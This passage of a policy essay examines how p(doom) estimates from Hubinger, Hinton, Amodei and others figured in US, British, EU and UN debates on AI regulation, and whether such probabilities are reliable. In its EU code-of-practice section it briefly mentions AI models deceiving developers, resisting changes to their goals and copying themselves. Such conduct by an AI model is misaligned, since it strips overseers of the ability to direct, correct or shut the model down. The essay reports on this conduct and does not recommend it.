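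The warnings may have influenced one provision of the bill. Casar told reporters that it would ban "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This is the recursive self-improvement that worried Hubinger, and the September 3 announcement doesn't mention it. But the announcement was only a summary, so the sponsors could have already written the provision and left it out of the announcement. If they added it after September 8, they were responding to Hubinger's account of how things might go wrong, which he could have given without stating a probability.

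The warnings may also have made it easier to find supporters inside the companies. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, quotes one of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, as saying that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The same report described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders wanted it to become an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

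Other Democrats called for measures that fell far short of a ban. Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was promoting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, which would require independent audits of AI companies. Lieu favored a kill switch. These proposals are compatible with a ban, so they don't amount to a public rejection of Sanders's bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

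In the week of the Senate briefing, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up an existing state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies. The order went further than anything Congress did that month.

### New York City asks for a probability

On October 5 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI with dozens of speakers on 14 panels. The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and give them a share of fines, to make companies disclose more about their AI tools, and to require outside approval for AI systems used in the city. Another proposal would create a kill switch run by the city.

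In his testimony, Coxon now said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this "could end in human extinction". That puts the chance of losing control above 50 percent, but it can't be read as five times Hubinger's figure, because Coxon described a different outcome and did not say how likely it was to lead to extinction.

Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, began her questions to the companies by asking how each would "quantify the risk" in the worst case. Schumer had asked for much the same thing in 2023. According to Dugan, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, no company gave a number. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". The Indian Express reports that she also said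 companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control.

If even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is far too high, as Dwyer accepted, a company can't defend its work by showing that Hubinger or Hinton exaggerated the risk tenfold. Bourgon had made the same argument to Schumer's forum, and Krueger to Sanders's panel, to support strict regulation or a halt. Dwyer also accepted that the developer has to make the case for safety. Bengio and Russell had asked Congress in 2023 to make this a legal duty.

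Dwyer's answer avoids saying whether OpenAI meets this standard. Someone who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe, and considers 1 percent unacceptable, needs some other reason to believe the true figure is well below 1 percent. An "extremely strong case" that people can control a model is itself a claim that the chance of losing control is very small. Dwyer didn't say how small it would have to be, or who would check. She said that what mattered was "the commitment to safety", which an outsider can't measure.

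The size of the risk also matters because companies keep training new models. If each one carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, independent of the others, the combined risk from twenty of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percent. By Dwyer's standard that is unacceptable, although each model on its own falls well below the lowest figure she named. A regulator who wanted to apply her standard would therefore have to decide how much risk to allow for each model, or each year.

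There was a reasonable case for not giving a number. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate one, and any figure OpenAI's representative named would have been treated as the company's official p(doom) by that evening. But Dwyer could have said what evidence would satisfy OpenAI that a model was safe enough to train, and what the company would do if it couldn't get that evidence.

Menin then raised Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to give as many people as possible access to the technology. Dwyer was weighing risks against benefits, which requires at least a rough idea of how large the risks are.

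### Congress after the election

The November election gave Democrats control of the next House. On November 18, House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wanted his kill switch bill passed before the old Congress ended, but on November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. Around November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but by November 26 no new bill text had followed.

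| Measure | Before September 8 | After September 8 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | Lieu promoted it again | In House committee, November 26 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 3 | Introduced September 23 and 24 | In committee in both chambers; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a June draft | Trahan outlined changes on November 19 | No revised text by November 26 |
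| Select committee on AI | None | Gallego proposed it publicly | Jeffries undecided on September 11 |
| New York City bills | None | Hearing on October 5 | Under consideration on October 5 |

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He said there was "a real possibility" that it could escape human control, and in a post on X the same day he said its creators saw "a significant chance" that it would eliminate the human species. Common Dreams's report of the speech (2026) quotes no percentage from him. He conceded that his critics might be right and AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". Bengio had argued for caution on much the same grounds.

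In an essay on November 30, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining its latest model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Common Dreams incorrectly wrote that Anthropic had just announced it was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. In the essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for the power to block models whose abilities outpaced their safeguards.

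### How much the 10 percent contributed

Members of Congress had heard figures like Hubinger's before. Musk had given Cruz a similar one in March 2025, and Hinton had been giving similar percentages since 2024. Neither estimate had led dozens of members to demand action within three days, so a number of that size was not enough by itself to cause such a response.

Several things besides the published probability could explain why lawmakers spoke up when they did. The summer's hacking incidents had made loss of control easier to imagine. Coxon had given up stock to speak, and Hubinger still worked for the company whose lack of a plan he was describing. The election was eight weeks away. These circumstances all coincided, and there is no similar week without the published probability for comparison, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

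Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging "extreme caution" about the pace of AI. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* discusses it alongside the two Anthropic warnings, which are only partly comparable. Pachocki was more senior than either Anthropic researcher, yet Solender credits Coxon with setting off the alarm in Congress. This could be because Coxon resigned or because he said plainly that people might die, but a probability can't explain it because he didn't give one.

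The number may have had more influence on what people asked afterward. Menin wanted the companies to quantify the worst case, and within a day Victoria Derbyshire had asked Hinton about Hubinger's 10 percent on *Newsnight*. A questioner can ask about a specific percentage, and a witness who won't give one has to explain why.

The number's effect also depended on who gave it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. If he is right, the figure was persuasive largely because of Hubinger's job, and Congress would have worried less if the same figure had come from someone outside the industry. The figure may also have made his warning sound more considered than "AI could kill all humans" would have alone. Only a survey experiment that varied both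 the number and his job title could separate the two effects.

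## Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

In 2023 three political leaders cited warnings about AI catastrophe in public remarks without giving a probability. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters in June that scientists were calling AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI in a speech on September 13, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, did the same on October 26.

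The European Union passed a binding law, Britain set up an institute to test AI models, and the UN created a panel of scientists. The clearest examples of politicians quoting percentages came later, in January 2026, from two members of the House of Lords who held no government office.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) discussed loss of control over AI last, after weapons, terrorism and crime. He placed it among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" but gave no numerical probability. He told people not to lose sleep over it and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to take it seriously because the consequences would be so grave and because the developers themselves were warning about it.

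Sunak then announced that Britain would "not rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something people didn't yet fully understand. The government would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, building on a taskforce that had already received £100 million. Bengio also starts from ignorance about the future, but concludes that developers should have to prove their systems safe. The two views are compatible if the institute's studies later lead to a law, but companies can keep releasing models in the meantime.

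A government paper published with the speech said there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. That claim is weak enough for almost anyone to accept, since it is consistent with both Ng's figure of one in ten million and Hinton's of one in ten.

The following week, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Sunak's summit in Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not say how likely such harm was. Leaving out the likelihood probably made agreement easier, as it had for the signatories of the extinction statement.

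Kamala Harris, the US vice president, argued for a broader meaning of "existential" while in London for the summit. She asked whether the threat was not existential for an elderly man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to address such harms as well as the larger threats.

### A "remote chance", according to the Lords

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materializing. The committee thought it "almost certain" that they would not materialize within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten.

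The committee had heard conflicting evidence. Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. He said the models didn't warrant a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change, which is nearly a direct rejection of the comparison in the extinction statement. Russell said language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that solving this would take more than twenty years. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential catastrophe would require.

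This evidence supports the three-year judgment better than the ten-year one. Blunsom and the Oxford researchers were describing existing systems, and Russell did not rule out a breakthrough within the decade.

The only percentage in this part of the report was a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035, which the committee attributed to "some surveys". This is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, but it does give the committee's judgment some support. If a catastrophe requires human-level AI, then

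P(catastrophe by 2035) ≤ P(human-level AI by 2035) = 0.1,

and the probability is lower still if human-level AI might turn out to be safe. However, the AI Impacts survey published a month before the committee's report put a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task as early as 2027. With that date, the upper limit for 2035 would be well above 10 percent.

The committee's wording is also ambiguous. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "remote chance" means up to about 5 percent, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 percent or more. On that scale, if catastrophe is "highly likely" not to happen within ten years, there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will, which contradicts "remote chance". Hinton gave the same range ten months later, but for a period of thirty years. The committee was probably using the phrases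 more loosely, but without percentages its readers had to guess what it meant.

The legislators considered extinction a remote possibility. They recommended that the government keep watching for existential risks without letting them distract it from AI's opportunities or from more immediate dangers. They still wanted the AI Safety Institute to study how catastrophes might come about and what the warning signs would be, and they called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, a stricter rule than Sunak had asked for.

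The full House debated the report that November, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, said the country could not "afford to let fear dominate the conversation". Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the committee had spent only seven of its 259 paragraphs on existential risk. He called the risk small but asked what the government was doing about it, quoting the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared precautions against global disasters to fire insurance.

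### ControlAI's campaign

The Labour Party, by then in power, had promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the same month as the Lords debate, the campaign group ControlAI began systematically briefing lawmakers about the risk of extinction.

Parliamentarians who support the campaign sign ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. It paraphrases the 2023 statement on extinction, praises specialized AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to deliver the regulation it had promised. It includes no probability and doesn't commit signatories to a ban on superintelligence. A Labour MP could sign it without asking for anything beyond the party's manifesto.

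*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 people had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. The MPs who signed make up about 7 percent of the 650 in the Commons, which is a lot for a small group relying on cold emails but too few to pass legislation. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, who was the minister for AI when Sunak decided not to rush to regulate it.

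Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, also credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords. Campaigners have an interest in making such claims, but this one has some independent support, since the two peers who opened debates on superintelligence in January 2026 both thanked ControlAI for its help.

The group also drafted a private member's bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to stop the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

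### Percentages in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first of the January debates. His question, printed in the House of Lords Library's briefing, cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. According to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax said Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25 percent.

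Amodei had given that range in a 2023 podcast, but for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which could mean a collapse that people survive. Fairfax therefore made the estimate sound more alarming than the original, as Axios did with Amodei's later figure of 25 percent.

Fairfax wanted the government to publicly recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban. None of the next seven speakers repeated his percentage. Lord Goldsmith quoted the extinction statement instead, and Baroness Kidron, who had signed ControlAI's statement, spoke mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Baroness Cass said that if AI executives were worried, so was she. Any serious warning from the executives would have supported that conclusion, even without a number.

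Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the debate that followed (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Strasburger, who had earlier spoken of a small risk, said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome "as bad as human extinction". He added that reviews of expert opinion suggested a 5 to 20 percent probability of existential catastrophe.

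The survey was presumably the one by AI Impacts. His "majority" is open to the same objections as Harris and Raskin's "half of AI researchers", and he didn't name the reviews behind his second range. But like Bourgon's and Krueger's, his argument didn't require either figure to be exact, because he thought even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry.

The peers who disagreed with him disputed the remedy. Lord Tarassenko, an independent member, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on making safety tests compulsory. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, accepted that there was "real danger" and called a moratorium "highly desirable", but didn't expect one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.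 Tarassenko and Neville-Jones doubted that a moratorium could work, so a higher estimate of the risk would not have met their objections.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, began with the "transformative potential" of AI for science, public services and growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reports that she rejected the moratorium and said the best protection for Britain was to become a global leader in developing and using AI. Three days earlier, in an answer printed in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government had said that people were still debating what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable.

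Ministers did use one number, a date. On February 3, Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A minister can quote that date without taking a position on whether such systems would be dangerous, and Leong followed it with a remark about their impact on the economy and national security.

In June, a peer opening a debate still described the government's approach as voluntary and "wait-and-see" (Westminster Brief, *AI Regulation Bill*). That summer a new prime minister appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Berger told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that she welcomed the appointment but still wanted the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a security threat. By September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill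 on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) still depended on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The first draft treated AI mainly as a matter of product safety and fundamental rights, and placed the strictest duties on uses such as hiring and policing. It had few provisions for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

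Legislators were therefore already rewriting the bill when the warnings of 2023 arrived. In April, a group of members of the European Parliament working on it responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They said they shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", and promised rules designed for the models behind systems like ChatGPT. The Parliament adopted its position in June. In September, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, called for a global panel on AI modeled on the one for climate change, and presented the AI Act as a blueprint for the world.

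The three negotiating texts published by the Commission, the Council of member states and the Parliament give no probability of extinction. The final talks were private, so someone may have mentioned one there. The hardest public argument that autumn was about industry. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and the French and German governments had promising AI companies to protect. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable models.

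The Act applies these duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar later chose for their pause. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

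The EU's AI Act doesn't mention extinction, but an introductory passage does cover loss of control. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. Legislators who thought loss of control was unrealistic therefore had several other reasons to vote for the section.

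The code of practice of July 2025 is more specific. Companies can voluntarily use it to show they are complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks. One is loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

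For each of the four risks, a company first works out how the harm could happen and tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, such as deceiving its developers or resisting changes to its goals. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, allowing a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

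The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. European law therefore calls for a company to estimate the probability of harm from the particular model it built, and to support that estimate with test results. Ng had asked Congress for similar estimates, but he wanted public agencies to make them.

The code also lets companies use verbal ratings such as "unlikely" instead of percentages. These ratings can be as ambiguous as the committee's "highly likely". Two companies could use the same word for risks of 1 percent and 20 percent. The European AI Office, which supervises the rules, can ask what a company meant and demand the evidence.

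### Three years of speeches at the United Nations

Guterres repeated his warning at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on July 18, 2023. He said the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Zeng Yi, later one of Sanders's guests, told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. None of the three gave a percentage for the risk.

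Several states had other priorities. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for developing countries to have equal access to AI and accused some developed countries of seeking technological dominance. Russia's representative doubted that the Security Council was the right place for the discussion. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI by consensus, and these also focused on development. The United States led the one on using safe AI for sustainable development, and China led the one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. Neither resolution is binding.

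The experts invited to the Security Council's December 2024 meeting, chaired by the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, were LeCun and Li, neither of whom was likely to quote a high risk figure. Bengio was among the experts at the meeting on September 24, 2025, chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. Lee cited Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to be dangerous, but not his 10 to 20 percent risk estimate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

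A year later, on September 23, 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the Council in person. Hubinger had published his 10 percent estimate fifteen days earlier. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, Altman said things could go "very badly" if people lost control of the future to AI, or if a few people used it to gain too much power. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

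None of the remarks quoted in the press includes a probability, although Amodei had given Axios one almost exactly a year earlier. He may have judged that foreign ministers would respond better to proposals. He asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio argued against treating the danger as outside people's control. He said the race between companies was "not a law of nature" but the result of their own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Russell had given Schumer's forum much the same reason for refusing to name a p(doom).

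The governments replied with familiar positions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, although his government's testing regime still relied on the companies' consent. France wanted an international framework, and China wanted stronger rules and emergency procedures. Kratsios again opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own expertise and share what worked. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and did not want to stifle its growth.

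As a permanent member, the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution. The UN's main achievement was the scientific panel the General Assembly created in 2025, with Bengio as one of its chairs. The panel can report the evidence to governments but can't prescribe policy.

### What the comparison can support

| | Percentages quoted | Warning without a percentage | Result by late September 2026 |
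|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Fairfax, 10–25%; Strasburger, "at least" 10% and 5–20% | Sunak's speech; ControlAI's statement | Institute with voluntary testing; no frontier AI bill |
| European Union | None in the published negotiating texts or the Act | Von der Leyen's speech | Binding duties for models with systemic risk |
| United Nations | None in the speeches quoted above | Guterres in 2023; Amodei, Altman and Bengio in 2026 | Nonbinding resolutions; a scientific panel |

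Only British politicians quoted percentages, and Britain didn't pass a law. The order of events suggests that the percentages weren't the cause. Sunak chose not to regulate more than two years before Fairfax and Strasburger spoke, and Labour's promised bill had also stalled before they did. Colgrain, another Conservative peer, complained about the delay in the same debate in which Fairfax quoted his figure.

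People who quote percentages tend to have the least power to act on them. A commissioner with a bill to pass has to discuss its provisions, while a backbench peer with no bill and four minutes to speak needs to draw attention to the problem. If this is common, percentages will appear more often where no law is coming, even if they have no effect on lawmakers.

Several other factors better explain the different results. The EU had a bill under way before the warnings began, while Britain had to start from nothing. The Lords committee noted in 2024 that Britain also lacked the EU's large market and its appetite for regulation. A company might accept strict rules to keep selling to hundreds of millions of Europeans, but British ministers could fear that strict rules in Britain would lead it to invest elsewhere. The UN has no legislature that can bind companies, and its most powerful members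 disagree about whether it should try to control AI.

The British, EU and UN cases are not independent of one another. Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the same sentence, the EU signed Sunak's declaration at Bletchley, and Bengio advised or addressed officials in all three. The cases are also so few, and differ in so many ways, that almost any account of what effect the percentages had will fit them.

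The EU passed a law that covers loss of control over AI, without stating a probability of extinction or, as far as the public record shows, debating one. Such a law therefore doesn't require a risk figure. Leaving figures out isn't enough to produce binding rules, however, since speakers at the UN also avoided percentages and no such rules followed.

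## Whether the figures are reliable enough to guide law

Under the EU's code of practice, a company estimates the probability that its own model will cause harm and supports the estimate with tests of that model. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe cannot be tested this way, and some critics conclude that lawmakers should ignore them. The fullest statement of this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

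Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must justify its restrictions with reasons that reasonable people couldn't reject. Stopping a company from releasing an open-source model burdens the company and its users, whereas someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to take the bet. They argue that a percentage can justify a restriction only if it is supported by the frequency of similar past events, a sound theory, or the judgment of someone with a good record on such questions, and that estimates of extinction from AI have no such support.

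### Frequencies, theories and track records

Car insurers estimate a new customer's risk from the past accident rates of similar drivers. They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. People estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence, or would lose control of it.

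Humanity's survival so far does not show that the risk of extinction from AI is low. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate should start from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero. But anyone alive to calculate that rate would get zero, including people living a week before extinction. Nearly all of human history also passed without AI, so there is no comparable record and the probability remains unknown.

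Estimates based on a long record can also mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the trend in data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a probability of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude of deaths, and extinction is about seven orders of magnitude beyond that. If the trend line curved down only slightly, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

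When an event has few precedents, a good theory can help researchers estimate its risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics helps show how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no accepted theory of this kind for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

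*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and derives rough estimates of p(doom) from that classification. If humanity dies only when every route to survival fails, p(doom) is the chance that the first route fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. With four routes, p(doom) is about 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of failing, and about 66 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. As in Ng's calculation, the inputs are still judgments, and because they are multiplied, modest differences between them can produce a large difference in the result.

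As titotal recounts, the statistician Nate Silver used a similar method in 2015 when he gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was probably more likely to survive the later ones, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. Ng's estimate of one in ten million has the same weakness.

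The figures therefore rest on judgment. Professional forecasters say they can put useful probabilities on events with no close precedent. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and rose to 70 percent by February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Governments also have to judge whether a war might turn nuclear, although nuclear weapons have been used in only one past war.

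Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skilled forecasters do well in geopolitics, but doubt that the skill carries over to predicting AI catastrophe. An excellent record on elections would not be a reason to believe someone who predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. In September 2026, Gold made the same complaint about Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, noting that no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

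A good record can also hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Let ε be her minimum, here 0.01. Under logarithmic scoring, a common way to grade forecasts, she does worse on only a fraction ε of events, and by an average of about ε on each, so her overall average suffers by only about ε². Luck affects the scores much more than that. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts *N*, so telling the two forecasters apart takes roughly

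*N* ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

forecasts. No one will ever make that many.

This argument is a good reason not to trust anyone to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it works less well against the figures that campaigners usually quote. If someone correctly gave fifty unrelated events a 10 percent chance each, the chance that none would happen is about 0.5 percent, so an exaggeration of this size would soon become apparent. Forecasters can therefore check each other on nearer questions about AI, and trust people less if its progress constantly surprises them. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. But someone who correctly predicts when AI will pass an exam may still be wrong about whether a much more powerful system would kill people.

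### Hinton's wild guess

Hinton conceded to CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," according to Axios, and added that such people were giving their gut feeling. If he is right, a legislature can't treat his estimate of 10 to 20 percent as it would treat an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will fail.

Unreliable figures don't show that the risk is small. Huang, who dismissed Hinton's number as unscientific, has said there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Hinton replied that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody could accurately calculate the risk from an unprecedented technology. Huang's claim covers only about four years, so it doesn't strictly contradict Hinton's figures, but it is no better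 supported.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem, because they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast such things. They promised to give their reasons in a later essay. They also think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they need to say less about the possibility that risk estimates are too low. Bengio and Russell put the burden on the developer, as the law does with new medicines. The two sides disagree about whether building frontier AI is more like publishing a book or selling a drug, and no risk estimate can settle that.

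Admitting ignorance doesn't justify choosing a middling percentage. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at 5 percent, because a lower number would sound overconfident. His figure is 700 times the best scientific estimate, which is about 1 in 14,000.

The format of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The respondents were not experts, but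 the result is a reason to doubt that a stated percentage reflects a stable belief.

Listeners add more uncertainty because they can interpret the same figure differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said her p(doom) of 15 percent made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a number about a thousand times smaller before using that word. They say experts turn vague fears into percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather drop the numbers. They praise the 22-word extinction statement for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it. But words can be just as unclear as numbers, as the House of Lords committee's "highly likely" was.

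Governments often have to act without a reliable frequency or theory. When CBS News asked about Coxon's resignation, a British government spokesperson promised to keep policy decisions "grounded in the evidence" (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). For a danger with no precedent, though, much of the available evidence is expert judgment. Defense ministries don't wait for a verified probability before planning for wars that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that voters accept such planning because they can understand how wars start. That would be a reason for AI experts to explain how a catastrophe could happen, which would help legislators more than another percentage.

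### What a legislator can make of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also gave experts months to persuade one another in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind.

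| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid them to persuade others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

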